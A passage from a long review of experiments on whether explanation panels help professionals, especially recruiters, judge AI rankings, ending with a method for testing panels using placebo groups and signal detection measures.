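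Wan and colleagues have a partial answer. The two groups of counsellors were similar in age, education, gender and length of service, though not in the number of people they saw each month. A general difference between centres, such as more careful staff, would also not explain why confidence varied with the content of the panel. But a more specific difference might explain the result for graduates. If graduates near the three centres with panels had more trouble finding work than graduates elsewhere, counsellors there would have been wrong more often when they overrode graduates' high-risk ratings, whatever the screen showed.

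The pandemic makes this harder to dismiss, since it began halfway through the trial and could have affected some local job markets more than others. A high rating might also have changed the outcome it predicted by leading the service to give someone more help. The trial gives reason to worry that accurate panels can mislead professionals, but it can't establish how large the problem is.

### Fraud analysts, clinicians and maths scores

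Researchers can test professionals and still check their answers by giving them old cases with known outcomes. Jesus and colleagues did this in 2021 with fraud analysts, real card transactions and a fraud model already in use. The analysts first judged transactions from the raw data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method.

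Analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A vendor could report that explanations improved accuracy, but this would be true only in comparison with the score alone. The data-only stage was needed to show that analysts were more accurate without the model.

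Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment in conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Among other changes, they judged decisions by the money at stake, since blocking a good customer's large order costs a shop more than missing a small fraud. They found no evidence that any of the explanation methods helped analysts more than the score alone. Both experiments used only a few analysts, so they could have missed modest effects. Still, the contrast between them shows how much the apparent value of the same explanations can depend on how success is measured.

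A larger experiment tested whether explanations help professionals notice a biased model. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time unaided. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

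The biased models' heat maps often highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease, so clinicians could have noticed that something was wrong, but few seem to have done so. Two-thirds of them had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, which may be why an odd heat map did not alarm them. A one-line warning had helped in the experiment on flat prices, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one.

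Recruiters may pay less attention as a system improves. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 job applications and asked them to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. The applicants had taken a maths test, so the recruiters' judgements could be checked against scores they couldn't see. Recruiters with a better AI made less accurate judgements than recruiters with a worse one. They spent less time on each application and accepted the AI's choice more readily. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that the experienced recruiters were the ones who benefited from the lower-quality AI.

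Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the advice, not the explanation, so the study isn't evidence about panels. But it suggests that if a panel made a system seem more competent than it was, an experienced recruiter might stop contributing the knowledge that justified having her review the list.

### What LinkedIn's 8 per cent measures

Companies that run ranking systems can test them on a larger scale than most academic researchers can. The largest published trial of an explained ranking is LinkedIn's test of Account Prioritizer, a tool that shows sales staff explanatory sentences from CrystalCandle. Jena and colleagues report that the tool raised renewal bookings by 8.08 per cent.

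Each salesperson in the trial had from about five to more than sixty accounts. LinkedIn randomly split each person's accounts into two groups, matched for size, region and type of customer. It showed scores with explanations for one group and no scores for the other, where the salesperson relied on intuition and knowledge of the customer as before. The trial lasted six months and covered about 4,500 accounts in each group. The researchers compared each account's renewal bookings with its target, counting only staff who had opened the tool at least once.

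The control accounts had neither scores nor explanations, so the trial can't show whether the explanations contributed to the gain or the scores produced all of it. In a different market, *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) found that recommending workers to employers raised the share of technical vacancies filled by 20 per cent, which shows how much recommendations can achieve on their own.

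Press coverage gave the explanations more credit. The Cyprus Mail reported that revenue rose by 8 per cent after LinkedIn gave its sales team software that "not only predicts clients at risk of cancelling, but also explains" its conclusions. According to the same article, LinkedIn had shown scores without explanations in 2020 and added written reasons in July 2021, so it already had a version without explanations that could have served as a control.

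Even the effect of the whole package is uncertain. Every salesperson had both scored and unscored accounts, and limited time. If the scores led them to shift time from unscored accounts to scored ones, the gap between the two would widen even if total sales stayed the same. Staff also knew which accounts had scores, and Jena and colleagues acknowledge that some placebo effect may remain. They considered showing distorted scores on the control accounts but judged this unfair to staff, whose pay could depend on the results.

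A second analysis compared 280 salespeople who went from occasional to regular use of the tool with 596 who stayed occasional users. The regular users' results improved by 20.4 per cent relative to the others. The researchers matched the groups on factors such as region, account size and length of service, but couldn't match them on motivation. Someone who starts checking a sales tool every month may also have started making more calls. Both groups had access to the same explanations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations either.

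Yang and colleagues report a more relevant result. They say CrystalCandle's sentences led staff to adopt the model's recommendations more often, and raised revenue, "when compared to previous approaches". That would be good evidence if the sentences were the only change from the old approach.

The explanations may have helped less directly. According to the Cyprus Mail, the bare scores had not fully convinced sales staff, who were unsure how to act on them, particularly when a renewal was about as likely as not. A focus group told LinkedIn that staff wanted the reasons, partly to check them against their own knowledge. If written reasons persuade staff to use good scores, sales should rise even when no one uses the reasons to catch mistakes.

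### Recruiters who skip the list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can look through the recommendations or go straight to searching by hand, and they usually contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and found that recruiters skipped the recommendations for 21,695 of them, or 37 per cent.

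An earlier paper by the same researchers covered the first 17 months of use. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, the paper found that ingrained habits and a lack of trust in AI held back adoption at first. Laboratory experiments miss this kind of under-reliance because participants have to look at whatever the researchers show them.

The 2026 paper measures gender balance, not the quality of the choices. It divides women's chance of being contacted by men's, so that 1 means equal chances:

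| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the recommended list, if the software contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
| Contacted after a manual search only | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Contacted in a manual search after checking the list | 0.88 |

The first and third figures differ, so recruiters who used the list did not simply contact the people at the top. They looked further down or passed people over, and ended up with a more balanced group. Balance also improved at each stage from seeing a search result to opening a CV to contacting someone, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny. They suggest that workload explains some of the monthly variation, since Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods.

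It is less clear whether checking the recommendations made the later searches more balanced. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. If they skipped it more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, the manual searches for those jobs would have produced fewer women anyway. The figures also compare women and men across the whole database, not among the people qualified for each job.

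The Jobindex paper describes no explanation panel, so it can't show whether giving reasons would bring in the recruiters who skip the list or make those who use it less selective. It also doesn't show whether recruiters chose good candidates, because Jobindex doesn't know who gets hired. It knows only how candidates responded, which indicates their interest in a job rather than their ability to do it, and 71 per cent of the 1.3 million people contacted did not reply.

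### Agreement on 888 labels out of 927

Agreement is much easier to collect than outcomes. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment system that replaces a single match score with eight labels. A panel might show "title: match", "skills: partial" and "certification: not required". Recruiters could confirm or change a label, and the researchers collected 927 of these decisions. In 888 of them (96 per cent), the recruiter's final answer was the same as the label shown.

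That could mean that the labels were nearly always right, or that recruiters let most mistakes through. Suppose that recruiters changed only labels that were wrong. They changed 39, and the number of wrong labels then depends on how many of the mistakes they noticed:

| Share of mistakes that recruiters noticed | Wrong labels among the 927 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 4% |
| Half | 78 | 8% |
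| One in four | 156 | 17% |
| One in ten | 390 | 42% |

Every row produces the same 96 per cent agreement. To choose between them, someone would have to judge the same CVs without seeing the labels.

The paper also reports that recruiters' decisions matched a language model's labels in 924 of 927 cases. This model had labelled the system's training data, but the recruiters did not see its labels when they made these decisions. The figures imply that its labels matched at least 36 of the recruiters' 39 corrections, so most of the corrections were probably not careless.

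It is much weaker evidence about the labels that recruiters left alone. The system on the screen was trained to imitate the language model, so it would have picked up many of the same mistakes. If a recruiter accepted one of those mistakes, the recruiter, the system and the language model would all agree on a wrong label. The developers had also revised the language model's instructions in response to recruiters' feedback, which would make it reproduce recruiters' habits, including bad ones. Zhao and Wei warn in their review that human agreement does not guarantee truth.

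The 927 decisions are also an unusual sample. Recruiters reviewed 873 candidates but opened the correction form for only 144 and recorded something for 120. They may have opened it mainly when a label looked wrong, in which case the system did better overall than the 96 per cent figure suggests. Or they may have skipped it when they were busy and checking least. Seniority was the only label they changed often, for 34 of the 120 candidates, perhaps because recruiters have firm and differing ideas of what "senior" means.

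Chekin and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They call the result operational agreement, not accuracy, and say they did not measure shortlist quality or the time recruiters saved.

Asking for the recruiter's own answer first would remove much of the ambiguity. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used this method with workers sorting images, who chose a category, saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time, and then made a final choice. A first choice that matched the recommendation was the worker's own, so only a switch showed the AI's influence. In the résumé system, this method would separate recruiters who independently judged someone "senior" from those who accepted the word because it was on the screen. It would also double the number of judgements recruiters make and show them that someone could be tracking how often they defer to the software.

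### What professionals want to know

Interviews give some idea of why professionals ignore or accept a system's advice. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021) spoke to 15 recruiters and human resources staff who used AI to find or assess candidates. The software let them process applications faster and consider a wider pool of people. Some were still reluctant to rely on it because they doubted the accuracy of the data and had too little control over which candidates it matched.

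A list of contributing factors only partly addresses these complaints. It may show that the system has a job title wrong, as in the example of Adams's double-counted years, but it doesn't let the recruiter correct the title or tell the software to stop counting it.

According to MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect were more interested in why the model's prediction differed from what they had expected than in how the model worked. Even a simple model confused them if the names of its inputs weren't in plain language.

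When a job-centre counsellor expected a graduate to find work soon but the model rated the person as high risk, the panel listed six reasons for the rating. It did not show which of them outweighed the degree, on which the counsellor had based her expectation, or whether graduates with a similar history had in fact stayed unemployed. She could see that she and the model disagreed, but had no way to find out which was right.

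## Experiments on panels redesigned to be checked

Several research teams have tried to help people in the counsellor's position by redesigning the panel so that readers have to do some checking themselves. For example, readers might choose before they see the advice, or weigh evidence without a recommendation. Hardly any of these experiments used a ranked list, so applying their results to the recruiter takes some guesswork.

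### Choosing before the ranking appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think at the moment they decide, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. For example, the recruiter's software could hide the ranking until she had read the five CVs and named her own two candidates. She would then see the ranking and the panels, and could change her mind.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, people were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and ranked four replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate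 and suggested replacing a different one.

Some people saw this advice at once. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

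The obstacles more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was right, the share who found the ingredient fell from about 72 to 67 per cent (inferred from the averages), so the obstacles may also have led people to reject some good advice.

The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait, which would be much less work for the recruiter. The advice included a ranked list, but when the AI made a mistake, it ranked replacements for the wrong ingredient rather than putting the list in the wrong order. That is more like ranking candidates for the wrong vacancy than mistakenly placing Adams above Costa.

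A forcing step can also get users to examine the system's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some answered short questions about what its plan took for granted, and others considered how the result would change if a step were different. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking both kinds of question seemed no better, and possibly worse.

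A version for recruiters might read, "This ranking gives points for experience in the same industry. Does that matter for this job?" But Ghosh's participants reviewed a plan for one piece of writing, so none of them had to judge a ranking.

### Evidence for every candidate, and no ranking

A more radical design removes the recommendation. The recruiter would see the five candidates unranked and without match scores, each with evidence for and against. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI", arguing that software should help people test their own ideas instead of giving them recommendations to accept or reject.

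In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to classify the prices of twelve houses as low, medium or high. The model was wrong on half of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
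| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Evidence about all three prices reduced over-reliance by 21 percentage points and took no extra time. People also estimated the likelihood of each price slightly more accurately.

However, the benefit of removing the answer depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the same rates held for a ranking system that was right 80 per cent of the time. People shown its answer would wrongly follow or reject it in about 29 of every 100 cases, compared with about 30 for people shown only the evidence. At these rates, removing the answer reduces these errors only if the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time.

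Evidence can also mislead people without a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, all the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from a similar design. In it, 375 people estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group had to click to see SHAP factors for and against an above-median income. The other groups automatically saw the factors, the model's estimate, both or neither. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, though the group that had to click was the least accurate on average. People who saw factors took 52 to 57 seconds per case, compared with 41 for people working alone. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click opened the evidence in every round.

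When asked how they had decided, people working alone mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while people who could click for evidence mentioned 1.6. Even with the recommendation removed, the second group evidently relied on the software for some of their reasoning.

The number of options may partly explain why the two experiments disagree. On a yes-or-no question, evidence for one answer is evidence against the other, so listing the factors nearly amounts to a recommendation. With three prices, people could compare the evidence for each, and some of Le's participants noticed that it was about equally strong for two of them. A recruiter comparing five candidates faces a task closer to Le's. However, four cases per person is also very few for detecting a modest improvement.

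Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy can't show. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. They measured sensitivity, which is how well people tell real themes from false ones, separately from the decision criterion, which is how much evidence people need before they say yes.

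The designs differed significantly in criterion, which is how much evidence people needed before saying yes, but not in accuracy or sensitivity. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence than people working alone, and they needed the least when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

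If a similar shift happened in hiring, recruiters with panels would make as many mistakes as before, but they would interview more unsuitable people and overlook fewer suitable ones. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. It isn't necessarily harmful, because their participants set a high standard when working alone, and a lower one might suit some jobs better, depending on how serious a wasted interview is compared with a missed candidate.

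All three experiments used single cases with two or three possible answers. A recruiter could weigh the evidence on five unranked candidates, but with two hundred applicants she would need the software to choose a shortlist, and she would then be relying on a ranking she couldn't see.

### Reasons against Adams, when she trusts the system most

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the system's answer might be wrong. Adams's panel might read, "Adams ranks first, but two of the payroll posts may have been part-time." People would soon ignore such warnings if they appeared beside every candidate. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether it helps to show them only when someone's trust in the AI is high.

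Members of the public answered 30 science questions each, and doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each case, they gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence figure, gave a final answer and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, and 8 per cent when it was lower.

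For some groups, the software added a counter-explanation whenever trust was above 8. At those moments, over-reliance was 10 to 23 per cent lower than among people who never got one, and inappropriate reliance (the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance added together) was 19 to 36 per cent lower. For other groups, the software added reasons in the AI's favour whenever trust was below 5, and inappropriate reliance at those moments was 9 to 38 per cent lower. The paper's headline figure of "up to 38%" therefore comes from reassuring sceptical people.

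Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down, since a compulsory ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance at those moments.

A language model wrote the reasons for and against to fit whatever answer the simulated AI had given, so none of them described how the AI reached that answer. They were rationalisations, like the arguments about law-school questions that had made people follow wrong answers more often. Giving people the side of the argument they were inclined to ignore seems to have helped here. The warning about Adams's part-time posts could likewise prompt the recruiter to check the dates, even if those posts had not affected the score.

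This design would be hard to copy in recruitment software. Participants reported their trust after every case, when they had just learned the right answer, and recruiters rarely get that feedback. The researchers tried to infer trust from how people and the AI had performed so far, but their best method's estimates correlated only at about 0.5 with the reported ratings. The groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public, and each case was a separate multiple-choice question. A cruder rule might still work on a ranked list, such as showing a counter-explanation after the recruiter has accepted the top two candidates ten times in a row.

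### A link to the line in the CV

The recruiter can check "eight years in payroll" much faster if the panel links to the jobs and dates that produced the figure. If two jobs overlap, she will see it at once. This would partly meet Fok and Weld's standard that explanations should let readers verify an answer.

The closest evidence comes from the quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. They abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

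Nobody randomised which explanations cited clues. The AIs that cited them may have been better in other ways or answering easier questions, so the study can't establish cause, as stated in the paper. Explanations also seem to have played a small part. In recordings of the teams' discussions, 4.4 per cent of decisions about revising an answer were based mainly on an explanation, compared with 54.8 per cent on agreement between AIs.

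The players were also impressed by features that were poor signs of quality. Quotation marks and wording similar to the question were among the best predictors of which explanation they chose, while coherent reasoning better predicted which AI was right. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the six best predictors of both. A recruiter might trust a panel because it quotes the CV, without checking whether the quotation supports the claim. A link also can't show her what the system never read, such as Costa's cover letter. The players compared two suggestions for one question at a time, so the tournament didn't test links in a ranked list.

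### "Many recruiters would choose Costa"

The contrastive explanations described earlier compare two items that the designer or the reader has picked. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict which comparison the reader needed. The recruiter's panel might read, "Many recruiters would choose Costa, who has led payroll teams. Adams ranks higher because of the certificate and experience in the same industry."

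The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for an invented person. One model scored the exercises using weights learned from an expert's choices. Another, trained on ordinary people's choices, predicted which wrong answer people were most likely to choose. The software then subtracted the contributions for that answer from the contributions for the AI's suggestion, as a designer could subtract Costa's from Adams's. A language model then described the differences in words.

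The analysis covers 628 participants. They chose exercises for five invented people without help, then for 14 with whatever support their group received, and then for five more without help. The AI was right in ten of the 14 cases.

| Panel | Correct while using it | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
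| Contrast with the likely mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

The contrast with a likely mistake taught people more than ordinary reasons did, but it didn't help them while they were using it or protect them from wrong advice. That may be partly because, in the task the researchers built, the alternative in the panel was also wrong whenever the AI was wrong, and usually worse. Comparing Adams with Costa can't help the recruiter much if she should be looking at Dhillon.

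It is also unclear how much the prediction mattered. People who saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise got 41 per cent right afterwards, and the difference between them and people who saw the predicted mistake was not quite statistically significant. The comparison with no AI is even less secure, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent with an AI but describe no such rule for people without one.

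Answering first did not reduce over-reliance here, though it was one of the obstacles in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a panel that lists reasons against someone's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. A recruiter who picks Costa and then reads reasons to prefer Adams to Costa may give up a good choice.

The seven exercises appeared in alphabetical order, so people chose from an unranked list. The researchers expect such contrasts to be most useful for rankings and choices with many options, but expect people to learn less from them in hiring, where there are fewer chances to learn. In 2023, Castelnovo and colleagues proposed a contrastive method for rankings, but Kornowicz noted the following year that nobody had yet tested it on people.

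### Removing a factor and ranking again

The recruiter could also test the ranking herself. If she unticked "same industry" and Costa moved above Adams, she would know the order depended on a factor she might not care about. Unlike a written reason, the new order would come from the ranking system itself, provided the button really reran the ranking.

Two experiments described earlier came close to this. Bogani and colleagues let people correct the features behind an AI's answer, and the Amazon Web Services panel let them exclude a source. Neither experiment clearly showed that the controls improved people's choices, and neither used a ranked list of candidates.

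A control like this could also do harm. A recruiter who already prefers Costa could untick factors until Costa came first, and then present the ranking to the hiring manager as support for her choice. Recording which factors she removed would make this easier to spot.

### Effort, personality and habit

People may refuse to use a panel that requires more effort. In the meal experiment, participants found the designs with obstacles more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In the exercise experiment, people who had to answer first felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the contrast straight away.

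The measured burden on users is smaller than these complaints suggest. In the meal experiment, people rated their willingness to use the system frequently at an average of 3.6 out of 5 with obstacles and 3.8 without, not a significant difference. Kornowicz's participants took longer with evidence but did not report significantly more mental effort. At the pace of Benk and Miller's word puzzles, going without recommendations would add about 13 minutes to reviewing forty CVs. Real CVs might take much longer, but a company could save time by adding friction only to close decisions, such as Brandt against Costa. The recruiter would then be unprotected when the system was confident and wrong.

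Another worry is that forcing people to think helps mainly those who enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues checked this by dividing the participants in the meal experiment at the median score for need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, obstacles helped both groups find the right ingredient, raising the share who did so from 8 to 29 per cent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 among low scorers. When people also had to find the best replacement, high scorers improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while low scorers went from 3 to 6, which could be chance. Only the high scorers liked the obstacles less than immediate advice.

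Other experiments only partly support this worry. Need for cognition made no significant difference to what people learned from contrasts with a likely mistake. Open-mindedness did, and people who scored high on it got 52 per cent correct afterwards, compared with 42 per cent for people who scored low. Ghosh and colleagues found that personal traits affected how likely people were to revise their judgement, but over-reliance depended mainly on the design.

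The evidence is weakest on whether people get used to these obstacles. People spent about 15 minutes on the meal experiment and 35 on the word puzzles, too little time for an obstacle to become routine. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models when making decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing made people defer to software more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. The weaker results from counter-explanations that appeared every time are also consistent with people having stopped reading them.

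Practice can also improve judgement. When the two AIs disagreed, the quiz teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time at first and 75 per cent by the fourth round. But they were competing for prizes and could see which AIs had been wrong. A recruiter who has to name two candidates before every ranking, and seldom learns whether she was right, may type the first two names she sees to get past the screen.

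## How to test a panel in a ranking task

A company can test how its own recruiters would use a panel before relying on one. The test described here mostly uses pairs of candidates, because only one choice in each pair is right. It also includes some full lists to check whether the results hold for them too.

### Four groups of recruiters

The team randomly places each recruiter in one of four groups, and all four judge the same candidates. One group reads the CVs in random order, without AI. The other three groups see the system's ranking on its own, with a placebo panel, or with the real panel.

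| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Ranking only against no AI | The value of the ranking |
| Placebo panel against ranking only | The effect of having something that looks like an explanation |
| Real panel against placebo panel | The effect of what the reasons say |
| Real panel against ranking only | The whole effect of adding the panel |
| Real panel against no AI | The ranking and the panel together |

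If the real panel does better than the ranking alone, the comparison with the placebo shows whether the reasons deserve the credit.

The placebo is the hardest version to build. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) says that some researchers use placebos because even meaningless numbers can lead both experts and non-experts to trust an AI too much. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used a placebo to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. In hiring, a placebo can list randomly chosen true facts about the right candidate, in the same layout and at the same length as the real panel. This is better than borrowing another candidate's panel, because a recruiter would notice if Adams's panel described Evans.

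Even random facts tell the reader something about the candidate, so a team that wants a control with no information can add a version that only restates the ranking. People may find that version irritating, though. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people learning to solve puzzles were no more satisfied with placebo explanations than with no explanation, possibly because reading the placebos annoyed them.

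### Running the test

1. Collect pairs of candidates whose right order is known, and run the ranking system on them.
2. Make the system rank some pairs wrongly, and keep a record of which ones.
3. Give each recruiter one version of the screen for the whole test.
4. For each pair, ask for a choice and a confidence level before showing any AI output.
5. Show that group's version and ask for a final choice and confidence level. The group without AI simply looks at the CVs again.
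6. Tell nobody which answers were right until the test is over.

The second look in the group without AI matters because people sometimes change their minds just from rereading.

The team should plant errors in what goes into the system rather than edit the finished ranking. If someone swaps Adams and Costa by hand, their panels will still describe the original scores and may reveal the swap. If the software counts the overlap between two jobs twice, the panel will explain the wrong ranking as it would in real use. The planted errors should include false data, badly weighted factors and missing information, because a panel may expose one kind and hide another. The team can also use necessity and sufficiency tests to find panels that give false reasons for a correct ranking, and check whether these panels lead recruiters to reject good advice.

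Showing each recruiter the panel for only half of the pairs needs fewer people, but it can distort the estimate of the panel's effect. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) used data from a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. They simulated what would happen if judges followed the score more readily the more often they saw it. Depending on how the cases with scores were shared among judges, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for one group of defendants. The judges' behaviour in these simulations was assumed, not observed, but a similar problem could easily arise with panels. A recruiter who learns from some panels that the system counts industry experience may look for it when there is no panel.

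The share of wrong rankings in the test can also change how people behave. Raji and Liu describe people following a system less as they see it make more mistakes. If half the rankings are wrong in the test but only a fifth in practice, recruiters may be more suspicious than they would be in real use. Keeping the share realistic avoids this, but then each recruiter has to judge more pairs.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice. Recruiters who aren't paid for accuracy in a test may therefore follow the ranking more often than they would when filling a real vacancy.

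Asking recruiters to choose before they see the AI's ranking can itself reduce over-reliance. If they will normally see the ranking straight away, the test would make the panel look safer than it is. The team can check this by letting a random part of each group skip the first choice.

### The panel that raises the score

Suppose recruiters in two of the groups each make 100 choices between pairs, and the AI ranks 80 of the pairs correctly.

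| | Right rankings followed (of 80) | Wrong rankings followed (of 20) | Errors caught | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking only | 64 | 10 | 10 | 74 |
| Real panel | 76 | 17 | 3 | 79 |
| Following every ranking | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the panel raises accuracy by five points. But recruiters with the panel catch 3 errors instead of 10, and they would score slightly higher if they accepted every ranking without reading. If the placebo group followed 75 right rankings and 16 wrong ones, it would score 79, the same as the panel group, which would suggest that the reasons themselves had contributed nothing.

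The benefit also depends on how good the system is. If *p* is the share of rankings that are right, *H* the share of right rankings that people follow, and *F* the share of wrong rankings that they follow, then:

$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

In the example, *H* rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and *F* from 0.50 to 0.85. If recruiters behaved the same way with an AI that was right only 60 times in 100, the panel would lower their score from 68 to 63. They would score the same with or without the panel if the AI were right 70 times in 100. A panel could therefore help with payroll jobs, where the system has plenty of data, and do harm with a new kind of job, where the system makes more mistakes. A company could not predict this from overall accuracy alone, so it should always report *H* and *F* separately.

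### Willingness to follow and ability to judge

A panel can change how willing people are to follow the ranking, how well they tell right rankings from wrong ones, or both. The two measures that Benk and Miller used, sensitivity and criterion, separate these effects. Both come from signal detection theory, and for this test the formulas are:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

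The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero if someone follows right and wrong rankings equally often. The criterion, *c*, is negative if someone tends to follow the ranking and positive if they tend to override it.

In the example, the panel lowers sensitivity (*d′*) from 0.84 to 0.61 and the criterion (*c*) from −0.42 to −1.34. The criterion changes more, so the panel has mainly made recruiters more willing to follow the ranking, whether it was right or wrong. If they had kept their original sensitivity and still followed 17 of the 20 wrong rankings, they would have followed about 78 of the right ones, not much more than the 76 they did follow. With 100 choices per group, the fall in *d′* could easily be due to chance, although the fall in errors caught probably isn't.

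If a recruiter sees only four wrong rankings and follows all of them, *F* is 1 and *z* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number followed and 1 to the total, which gives 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. The paper also suggests placing surprising but true statements among the errors, because a test that counts only errors caught rewards people for being suspicious of everything. In a ranking test, these could be pairs in which the system correctly prefers someone whose CV looks odd, such as a strong candidate with a long career break.

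Another measure, *A′*, does not assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes it for recommender systems with explanations. *A′* runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. In the example, it falls from about 0.74 to 0.69.

A more direct test uses the choices people make before they see the AI's answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examined cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. It measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

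*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted its answer in only 34 per cent of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong, which implies a *d′* of about 0.4. The paper also examined 16 versions in which the AI gave an explanation or extra information, and found no clear pattern of better sensitivity.

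One proposed alternative is to have a person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, let a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decide. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It was also more accurate in 11 of the 16 versions with explanations, but did worse in three versions of a task in which people alone were barely better than chance. It required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. A company that has recorded its recruiters' first choices can work out, without running another experiment, how this method would have performed.

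### How much people rely on the ranking, and how well

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction without using bell curves. They take how often people follow the AI overall and calculate the best and worst scores possible at that rate. The quality of reliance, *Q*, is where the actual score falls between those limits, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

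| | Ranking only | Real panel |
|---|---|---|
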